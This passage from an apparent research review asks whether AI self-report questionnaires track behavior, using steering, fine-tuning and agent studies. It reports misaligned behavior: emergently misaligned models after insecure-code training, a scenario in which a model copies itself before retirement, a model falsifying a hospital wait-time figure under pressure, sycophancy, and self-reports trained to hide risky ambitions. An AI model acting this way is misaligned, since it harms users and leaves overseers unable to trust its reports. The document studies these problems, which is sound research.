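The features from contrasting answers changed both the questionnaire score and the vignette responses. Those from the label search raised the questionnaire score more than half as much as the first set did, but did not change the vignette responses. Berg and Lulla conclude that the second set changes only how the model describes itself. If they are right, steering can affect a self-report directly even when the prompt contains nothing to copy. A feature for Machiavellian concepts might make a model more likely to endorse statements on that subject without changing what it would choose.

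Kocielnik and colleagues found the reverse gap. Steering with directions derived from gambling decisions changed risk-taking far more than it changed self-reports. The two studies used different models and traits, but together they suggest that a direction's effects depend on the material it was derived from.

### The correlation between the changes

The changes in the table can go straight into the intervention covariance, with the questionnaire as the test $T$ and the vignettes as the behavior measure $B$. The mean changes over the five conditions are 0.672 and 0.868, and the correlation is

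$$r=\frac{\sum(\Delta T_i-\overline{\Delta T})(\Delta B_i-\overline{\Delta B})}{\sqrt{\sum(\Delta T_i-\overline{\Delta T})^2\,\sum(\Delta B_i-\overline{\Delta B})^2}}=\frac{4.92}{\sqrt{2.90\times 8.78}}\approx .98.$$

The correlation of .98, remarkable for any psychological test, depends heavily on the persona prompt, which alone contributes three quarters of the numerator. That prompt described the model as manipulating others for personal gain, which nearly determines the answers to both measures. Without that condition the correlation is .79, and with four points a correlation has to exceed .95 to be significant at the 5% level.

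The four points come from only two sets of features. Three of them use the same features at different strengths and lie almost exactly on a line, with a correlation above .99. They show that one intervention has a consistent effect, but they hardly count as three independent interventions. One set of features changed both measures, while the other changed only the questionnaire.

Another problem with the strong result for the first set is that Berg and Lulla chose their main setting partly because the two measures moved together there. Before the main experiment, they tried different numbers of features and strengths on both the questionnaire and the vignettes. They chose three features at strength 0.4, which raised both scores by 0.75. With one feature at the same strength, the vignette score rose by 0.25 and the questionnaire score by only 0.01.

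The label-search features were tested at the steering strength that suited the other set, without a separate search for the best strength. They may have needed a different strength to affect the vignettes.

The same trial runs also show why valid rates matter. With five features, the vignette score jumped to 4.00, but only 3 of the 12 answers were usable. On the questionnaire, 25 of 27 were. A high valid rate on one test therefore doesn't show that answers on another test are usable, even under the same intervention.

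### What the large effect sizes mean

Berg and Lulla report an effect of $d=10.62$ for the contrast features on the vignettes. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and in research on people a value of 0.8 counts as large. Here the standard deviation comes from five repeats of the same test on the same model, which gave nearly identical scores, so the large $d$ shows that the result is repeatable. The shift was 0.77 points on a five-point scale, and four of the 12 vignettes account for about three quarters of it. More repeats would not show whether the shift holds for other vignettes.

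The vignettes are also a weak stand-in for behavior, because the model only rates each one with a single digit and never acts. The system prompt, which was also used for the Short Dark Triad, begins "You are taking a personality questionnaire." At best the vignettes are a scenario test presented as more questionnaire items, so some of the joint movement may come from the shared format.

Another of their measures complicates the claim that the label-search features change only self-description. On 20 moral dilemmas, the original model endorsed harm 20% of the time. With the label-search features, it endorsed harm in 46% of the dilemmas where no moral theory supports harm and 56% of those where harm serves a greater good. The contrast features had almost the same effect (48% and 50%). Steering the contrast features in the opposite direction should have made the model kinder, but it also increased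 harm endorsement, to 40% and 36%. Any disturbance to the model may change its answers to the dilemmas, and the study did not include a random-feature control to test this.

The researchers also tested the three contrast features one at a time. The separate effects on the vignettes averaged 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which add up to 0.85, while the combined effect was 0.77. These averages don't support the researchers' argument that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones, although a few individual vignettes did change only when all three features were active.

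### Why the deception result is weak

Two of the 12 vignettes concern deception. In one the model could let a colleague take the blame, and in the other it could hide a car's defect from a buyer. Both stayed at the lowest score under every kind of steering, and the model's answers in a six-item deception game didn't change either. Berg and Lulla take this as a sign that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms, and suggest that safety training may have protected honesty in particular.

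The vignettes give this some support, although it comes from only two items. However, the Machiavellian prompt must have raised the score on at least one of them, assuming that the model answered all 12 vignettes. If both had stayed at 1, the average could not have exceeded 4.33, and it was 4.83.

The game adds little evidence. As in the fine-tuning study, the model plays the sender, and it recommends one of two options. Swapping the payoffs between the options did not change which one the model recommended. A sender trying to deceive or to be honest would have had to take the payoffs into account. The model seems simply to have preferred option B, so its unchanged answers are not evidence about deception.

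### Forced choices and open answers

In their main steering test, Frising and Balcells gave the model ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and had it pick the five that suited it best. Steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices from mostly introverted to mostly extraverted statements. The effect is real, but the test covered only one trait, and half of the statements came from the questionnaire that the researchers had used to find the direction.

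Steering had little visible effect on longer answers, such as how to handle an unhappy customer. This is limited evidence that self-reports changed while behavior stayed the same, because the researchers counted forced choices but read through the longer answers. They also added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, so its effect could fade over a long answer, whereas a forced choice follows almost immediately.

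When the system prompt described an extraverted character, steering no longer affected the forced choices. The model picked extraverted statements at every strength Frising and Balcells tried, including those that should have made it introverted. They couldn't steer harder because greater strengths turned the output to gibberish. Deployed assistants usually run with a system prompt, so measures that move together in a model without one may not do so when the same model is deployed.

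### Money and forgiveness

Economic games measure behavior better than ratings do, because the choices are in dollars. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic or self-interested. They then removed the instructions and had the steered model play. In the dictator game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

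The model's explanations changed too. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer with steering against altruism and almost never with steering toward it. The money was hypothetical, but a direction derived from dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers changed a numerical decision in a game. Most of the studies above offer weaker evidence of transfer between tasks.

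Steering against altruism worked less well. Mild steering made the model slightly stingier, but strong steering made it more generous again in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the reverse of altruism inside the model. The output also becomes less coherent under strong steering, which could also explain this result.

A judge model also rated how altruistic each answer was. In a game where the tested model could compensate a player it had harmed, the ratings tripled at the strongest setting, while the payment rose by only half.

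The judge's ratings and the model's choices diverged more sharply for forgiveness. Steering toward forgiveness raised the ratings in every game but made the choices less forgiving in some games. In one, the model could invest money with a partner who had kept everything the last time. It sent less as the steering grew stronger, writing warmly about rebuilding confidence while sending around $30 as a cautious first step.

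One could argue that a cautious first step after a betrayal is a form of forgiveness, which would make the amount of money a worse measure than the judge's ratings. Either way, a researcher who used only those ratings would have reported a success. A judge model's rating can depend on the tone of a text, so a behavior measure that relies on such ratings needs to be checked against the choices the tested model made.

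Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism vector did, so the model's own generosity and its expectations of others are at least partly separate. The same comparison could follow any steering experiment on self-reports, to help show whether the intervention changed the model's own tendency or its view of agents in general.

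### Steering against sycophancy and agreement with facts

Steering along a direction can also change the target behavior for the wrong reason. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested a direction meant to make Llama 3 8B less sycophantic. The direction came, as usual, from the difference between the model's activations when it disagreed with a user and when it agreed. Most tests of such a direction would check only whether the model agrees less with users' opinions.

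Buchan presented both sides of each topic in separate conversations. One user might say that cats are better than dogs, and another that dogs are better than cats. A model that agrees with both is deferring to the user. Testing both sides also helps avoid mistaking a stable preference for sycophancy. For example, the model nearly always agreed that books are better than movies, but it disagreed with the reverse.

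On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides an average of 93% of the time. Steering cut this agreement by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. When a neutral prompt replaced one that set up a chat between friends, even half the steering strength lowered agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. More than 88% of outputs were still valid at these strengths, so garbled answers don't explain the drop.

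The direction therefore pushed the model toward disagreement in general, rather than specifically reducing sycophancy. The model's opinions changed most easily on topics where it had no stable view. Buchan found that the activations for the two kinds of agreement differed, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally.

Steering can shift a test score and a behavior measure together without changing the trait if both measures depend on agreeing. For example, a questionnaire might ask a model whether it tends to go along with users, while the behavior measure counts how often it says yes to their opinions. Steering the model toward "no" would lower both, even if the model deferred to people as much as before.

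The usual matched control, steering with a random direction, would not have caught the problem. When Buchan ran it, the drops in the two kinds of agreement differed by only 7 percentage points, compared with 75 for the real direction. This shows that the effect depends on the direction's content and does not come from disturbing the model. Buchan could identify that content as disagreement only by testing true statements, which a less sycophantic model should still agree with.

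## Other explanations of joint movement

A score and behavior can move together without a shared disposition for reasons other than a general push toward disagreement. The model may be playing a character, or its developer may have taught it what to say about itself. Its answers may express general knowledge about AI systems. The intervention may change how the model uses a rating scale, and the supposed record of behavior may be another written test. Some of these would make a trait score invalid, while others would only change how we explain a valid score.

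### A character that answers and acts

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes AI assistants as characters that a language model simulates. During pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in doing so it learns to simulate real people, fictional people and AI systems. Developers then use post-training, which shapes the model's replies to users, to refine one character, the Assistant. Training the model to give a particular answer to a question makes the Assistant more like a character who would answer that way.

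On this account, training on insecure code gives the Assistant the traits of someone who would slip security flaws into a client's program. The model then writes what such a character would say, both when asked about itself and when asked for advice. Its self-reports and behavior therefore change together without the model inspecting its own tendencies.

A description alone can change a model's behavior in this way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of it doing so. Lu and colleagues found further evidence inside models, a direction in the activations that tracks how strongly a model identifies as an AI assistant. This direction exists before post-training, when it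 seems to represent assistant-like human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to decode from base models, which have had no post-training, as from finished assistants.

These findings fit the idea that post-training selects from characters the model learned in pre-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that representations carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them disproportionately often.

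If the persona selection model is right, it undermines claims of introspection but not necessarily validity. When a novelist makes a character more jealous, the character says different things to his friends and acts differently when his wife is late. Readers can predict his actions from his words even though he cannot introspect. Similarly, if the Assistant's recklessness determines both its questionnaire answers and its choices, then the score depends on a disposition, as the causal account of validity requires. Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant's traits to predict how it acts in new situations.

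The argument holds only if the same character both answers and acts, but characters sometimes describe themselves in ways unrelated to the system's conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by what "our ancestors" ate. Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order by hand and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. They discuss a possible "router", a mechanism that learns in post-training to choose different characters for different situations. A questionnaire might then bring out one character and a coding task another. They also report a preference that appears in text the model doesn't write as the Assistant. In their test, a user announces a coin flip that will decide whether the Assistant is given a dice problem or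 asked for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the poisoning program 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, but it shows that a preference can affect what a model writes when nobody has asked the Assistant anything.

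Whether models lack access to themselves is a separate dispute. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that a post-trained model makes more confident predictions after reading its own text than after reading another model's, especially when it wrote the text as the default Assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) concludes that this apparent self-recognition is recognition of the Assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that models can still detect changes to their own activations when they aren't playing the Assistant, though less reliably. These abilities concern a piece of text or a momentary internal state, so they don't show that a model has access to its lasting tendencies.

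A forum post, *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, objects to the idea of selecting a character. People form an idea of who they are from evidence about their past behavior and from reflection, which is not much like choosing from a fixed set of personalities. If AI systems come to do the same, their self-reports could match combinations of behavior that no familiar character would show.

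Training opposite tendencies in different domains would also make a good control. A researcher could train one copy of a model to be reckless with money and careful with medicines, and another copy to do the reverse. A model that only infers a stock character would probably describe itself as reckless or careful in both domains. If each copy's self-report matched its training in both domains, the reports would have to depend on the trained tendencies themselves. A second control would measure self-report and conduct again under a system prompt that describes an unrelated character. If the changes in both depend on the Assistant character, both should return to normal together.

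### Training that writes the self-description

A developer can change what a model says about itself more directly, by including self-descriptions in the post-training data. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training shapes self-reports in two ways. Persona installation teaches a model to describe a permitted inner life, with warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Attribution gating teaches it not to claim distress, loss of control or risky ambitions, though it can still readily attribute them to others.

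The researchers built a 48-item questionnaire with one scale for each process, scored from 0 to 1. They gave it to 206 openly available models and could score 183 of them. For 67 models, they compared the base version with the post-trained version. Scores on the permitted inner life rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average, and the average change was positive for each of the 11 developers. Scores on the gated content changed by .04 on average, but some models' scores rose by as much as .41 or fell by as much as .39.

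Comparing a model's answers as itself with its answers as a simulated person can reveal gating. In an earlier sample of 41 models, the lowest-scoring quarter endorsed distress items at a rate of .19 as themselves and .47 as a human, while the highest-scoring quarter endorsed them at .54 and .58. One post-trained Qwen model scored .08 on the gated content, compared with .47 for its base version. In the OLMo models, whose developer releases versions from intermediate training stages, the large changes came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies.

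Training examples that teach two behaviors separately could produce joint movement without a shared disposition. Suppose a developer's examples include both warm statements about the assistant and considerate replies to users. A model trained on them would give warmer answers on a questionnaire and treat people more considerately, but it would have learned each behavior separately. The covariance across developers would be positive if those who supplied more of one kind of example also supplied more of the other.

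Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in answer format weakens their evidence for persona installation. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers forced them to answer with a number from the scale, while post-trained models answered in their usual chat format. The average rise of .20 therefore combines the effects of post-training and format. The study also didn't record the models' behavior. The researchers leave open whether gating changes behavior or only the self-report, though they think frequent refusals by highly gated models hint that it changes only the self-report.

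A model could answer differently as itself and as a human without hiding anything. A calm person would also correctly attribute more distress to a typical person than to herself. A low score on the gated scale could be a trained denial or an accurate report, and only a behavior measure could distinguish them.

Direct writing also explains the lottery results poorly, because those training examples contained no self-descriptions. Questions about choices may be less prone to gating than questions about feelings. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the most robust items on the gated scale were first-person claims about felt states. But that scale also includes ambitions for power, so gating could also affect a questionnaire about harmful traits.

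The cleanest control uses four copies of the model: one trained on conduct, one on self-descriptions, one on both, and one on neither. The first two make up the comparison suggested for the Dark Triad questionnaires. If the questionnaire score rises only in the two copies whose training included self-descriptions, then training on those descriptions raised the score directly.

An easier control is to remove the model's tendency to refuse and give the questionnaire again. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing refusal increased correct detections of internal changes, but also increased false ones. If a trait score rose sharply after refusal was removed while conduct stayed the same, refusal had probably been holding the score down. This control would not work for harmfulness, because removing refusal also makes the model behave more harmfully.

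### Knowledge about AI assistants in general

A model might also answer a question about itself from what it knows about AI assistants. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar measured 12 models on nine behavioral evaluations, including tests of bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they recorded for each school subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates across subjects. The table shows averages over models and evaluations.

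| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about itself | .04 |
| Description, question framed as a conflict between its values | .09 |
| Description, question about capable AI agents in general | .16 |
| Description, choice of which of two situations has the higher rate | .22 |
| Exact test items, question about itself | .24 |
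| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | .35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, no question asked | .53 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking it about itself. When the models saw the exact test items, their answers correlated .27 with their own behavior and .25 with other models' behavior, so the answers contained hardly any information specific to the model that gave them.

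The models could still have had something specific to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that other models don't share as

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about .04 for knowledge questions, where all models score lower on the same subjects, but as high as .97 for an evaluation of how agents follow policies. A weak self-report is therefore unsurprising for the knowledge questions but surprising for the policy evaluation.

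The wording of the question affected how high the models' answers were. When asked what they would do, models tended to state a policy, and 72% of their answers were exactly zero. When asked about AI agents in general, they were more likely to estimate a frequency, and 49% of their answers were zero. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, naming the model itself lowered its description-based predictions by an average of .15.

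These correlations were measured across situations in unmodified models, which limits what they imply about joint movement. Fine-tuning a model on lotteries should leave its general knowledge of AI assistants much the same, so subtracting the original score from the new one should remove that knowledge's contribution. The objection that trait scores reflect generic knowledge is therefore serious for a single score but weaker for a change in score.

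An intervention can also make self-reports match behavior more closely by making the model's behavior more typical. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. On DiscrimEval, a test of demographic bias in decisions, the correlation between Gemma-4-31B's self-reports and its behavior rose by .41. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's behavior, which doesn't depend on Gemma's self-reports, also rose by .12. The researchers credit only the remaining .29 to self-knowledge. When they trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict properties of its individual replies, more typical behavior accounted for essentially all of the gain.

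Researchers could rule out generic knowledge here too with the control suggested for the lottery experiment, by asking matching questions about the model and about AI agents in general before and after each intervention. The difference between the changes in the two answers should then track the change in behavior. Blandfort and Pawar ran a similar check on unmodified models. They compared the difference between the two answers with how far each model's behavior departed from the average of other models, and found correlations from −.03 to .05.

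### What a numerical rating responds to

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared a model's self-ratings with its internal state instead of its conduct. They studied four states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models over 100 conversations of ten turns each. For each state, they trained a probe, which is a direction in the model's activations that separates two kinds of reply. The impulsivity probe, for example, separates replies the model wrote as an impulsive character from replies it wrote as a planner. After each of the model's replies in a conversation, they asked it to rate the state from 0 to 9.

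The ratings were almost unrelated to probe readings taken before the question. A difference of one standard deviation on a probe was associated with a difference of only .02 to .11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. When the researchers read the probes after the question, at the point where the model starts its answer, this rose to between .09 and .33. The question itself had shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary user message, and a question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much.

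Steering along the probe directions moved the models' ordinary replies and the ratings together. Another model judged that the replies shifted toward the intended state, and the ratings were on average 0.9 to 2.1 points higher than under steering in the opposite direction. On its own, this result would have seemed to support the validity of the ratings.

But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of .77 with the interest probe and .10 with the happiness probe. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. Something like the mood of the conversation may have moved them.

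The study concerned momentary states, so its results may not apply to trait questionnaires. A question could disturb how focused a model is at that moment without affecting its standing tendency to plan ahead. The probes also came from persona prompts, so they may have captured a writing style. The study still suggests a control that would work for traits. Under each intervention, researchers would ask for ratings of several traits for both the model and the user. If an intervention on impulsivity doesn't move the model's impulsivity rating more than the other ratings, the joint movement is too general to validate that rating.

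### An intervention that changes the scale

All of these comparisons assume that a 4 on a five-point scale means the same before and after the intervention. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, give reasons to doubt this for harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four model families on insecure code or, as a matched control, secure code. Each model then answered a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters, ten times per item. The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with the Big Five Inventory.

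| Measure | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: moral answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o: personality answers at either end of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Four families: average loss of repeatability, moral questionnaire | | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o: loss of repeatability, personality questionnaire | | 57% | 77% |

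After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers and were less likely to repeat them. Costa and Vicente call this persona-model collapse, a decline in the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them distinct. In one Qwen model, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

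Extreme answers can raise a trait score without any change of opinion. Suppose a model answers ten impulsiveness items on a five-point scale, with seven 4s and three 2s, for an average of 3.4. If fine-tuning turns every 4 into a 5 and every 2 into a 1, the average becomes 3.8. The model still agrees with the same seven statements, but it now appears more impulsive.

This effect can also grow with misbehavior and so create covariance. In two Qwen models, Costa and Vicente compared three harmful training sets with a set of good medical advice. The more misaligned a model became, the further apart its answers for different characters moved, with correlations of .90 and .96. Each correlation is based on only four points, and some of the changes were small, but the pattern is what one would expect if models changed how they use the scale as their conduct changed.

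General damage to the models does not explain the results well. No model family showed a statistically detectable loss of accuracy on a broad knowledge test after insecure-code training. All three versions of GPT-4o gave 300 correct answers out of 300 on a task that only required looking up a number in a table. But much of the loss in repeatability also appeared after secure-code training, so fine-tuning itself makes ratings less stable.

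A shift toward more extreme answers can't explain the largest changes in self-assessment either. Vaugrante and colleagues trained the full-size GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers. Its self-ratings had started at the harmless end of the scale, so making them more extreme would have kept them there. Costa and Vicente's models were also playing characters, and their ratings may be steadier when they answer as the default Assistant.

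One way to check the scale is to have the model answer as two characters whose levels of the trait are known, such as a careful planner and a compulsive gambler. The researcher then expresses the model's own score $X$ as a position between them, both before and after the intervention:

$$p=\frac{X-X_{\text{planner}}}{X_{\text{gambler}}-X_{\text{planner}}}.$$

Suppose the planner and gambler originally score 2 and 4 and the model scores 2.5, so $p=.25$. After fine-tuning, the two characters score 1 and 5 and the model scores 2. The model's raw score has fallen by half a point, but $p$ is still .25, so only its use of the scale has changed. This correction assumes that the model still represents the two characters properly, which is less certain if harmful training degrades that ability. Researchers should therefore check that repeated answers for each character agree.

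### Realignment and the length of answers

The evidence from reversing emergent misalignment depends on what else the realignment training changes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They measured misalignment by asking eight harmless questions 50 times each. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

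The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to match, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled, although what they report about the length-matched run is mostly this return of misalignment. They don't establish how longer answers produced the apparent realignment, and they tested only one model.

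The artifact is in the training data rather than in the questionnaire or the behavior measure, and Rao and colleagues did not ask their models about themselves. The artifact doesn't explain why self-assessment fell along with harmfulness in the realignment study. Short trivia answers also can't differ in length as much as financial advice can. But the result shows that good and bad training sets can differ in more than their moral content, and that these other differences can determine how quickly behavior recovers. A study of reversal should match the sets for length and style, and measure both self-assessment and behavior at many points during training. If the two have a common cause, they should recover at about the same time, whatever the length of the answers.

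### A behavior measure made of text

Several of the experiments used a written test, such as Berg and Lulla's vignettes, as a proxy for conduct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests are a poor guide to how AI agents behave. An agent here is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information and turns its output into actions.

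They identify two assumptions behind using described scenarios to measure a broad tendency such as safety. Scaffold-generalization is the assumption that a model's answers carry over to its behavior when a scaffold lets it act. Situation-generalization is the assumption that its behavior in one real situation carries over to others. They concentrate on scaffold-generalization because most benchmarks depend on situation-generalization.

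An answering model and an acting agent differ in their inputs, possible outputs, interactions with an environment and internal processing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that works at an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it can copy itself, and it must answer whether it would. In the agent version, the same news is in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office chat, and nobody points out that copying is possible or asks about it. A model that would answer "no" to the questionnaire might, as an agent, never notice the opportunity, or might copy itself for a technical reason without regarding this as a moral decision.

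If fine-tuning makes a model pick the darker option whenever a prompt lists several, its scores on two text tests will move together. That would be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it has to think of the dark option itself.

Comparing changes gives some protection against this objection. Suppose putting a model in a scaffold always makes it 10 percentage points more likely to break a rule than its written answers suggest. The written answers would then understate every model's rule-breaking, but the changes between versions would still be correct because the 10 points would cancel. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that scaffold-generalization is an open empirical question. For joint movement, the relevant question is whether the gap between answers and actions stays constant when the model changes.

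### Judging one way and acting another

The gap seems to vary, even within text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models 248 scenarios in which breaking a norm would bring an advantage. In one, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. Reporting a figure below 30 would bring a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model judged what Dana should do in one conversation, then took her role and chose an option in a separate one.

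OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. When playing Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it took an action it had judged wrong about one time in five. This happened less often in matching scenarios without the pressure, so the switch from observer to participant can't fully explain it.

The gap depended on post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had it, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built on the same Llama 3.1 weights, showed no detectable gap. To rule out an insensitive test, Reblitz-Richardson also instructed every post-trained model to take the wrong action and checked that the test registered it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 are effectively one base model after two different interventions. A researcher who compared only their judgments would miss a difference in what they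 choose under pressure.

The study is limited because the "action" is still a letter chosen from a menu, and because the model could reason before judging but not before acting. When OLMo and Llama could reason about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgments, so part of the gap may come from answering too quickly. But reasoning also moved OLMo toward following a written rule in scenarios where doing so would harm an absent third party, so the improvement wasn't purely moral.

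Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied actions with immediate consequences, though in a very simple world. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated its beliefs about its situation from its activations, and the value it placed on each situation from its earlier moves. They then calculated how much value it lost by not acting on its beliefs:

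$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb E_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb E_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

Here $q$ is the estimated belief about the current situation $s$, $a$ is the chosen move, $T$ gives the situation that follows a move, and $g$ is the estimated value of that situation. The gap $R$ is zero if the model made the best move according to its own beliefs and values. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it could reason first. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it.

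The estimates are rough, since the values inferred for moves made without reasoning predicted only 29.2% of new moves, each of which had four possible directions. The experiment concerns beliefs about a grid, not traits, but it is relevant because a model can hold information, and even report it, without acting on it. Okcu and colleagues also found that replacing part of the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision redirected its moves, while editing its activations had little effect. A steering experiment that changes a self-report may likewise fail to change what an agent does.

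Controlling for shared format requires measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Plisiecki and colleagues did this across different wordings of their questionnaire. Scores for the same trait correlated .84 between wordings, compared with .27 for different traits. An intervention study could measure impulsiveness and dishonesty using both questionnaires and logs of an agent's actions. Across interventions, changes in impulsiveness questionnaire scores should correlate more strongly with changes in logged impulsive actions than with changes in dishonesty questionnaire scores. The logs would have to come from tasks that never present the choice as a test of character. For instance, an agent that pays invoices could find a suspicious one among fifty ordinary ones, and the log would record whether it checked the supplier before sending the money.
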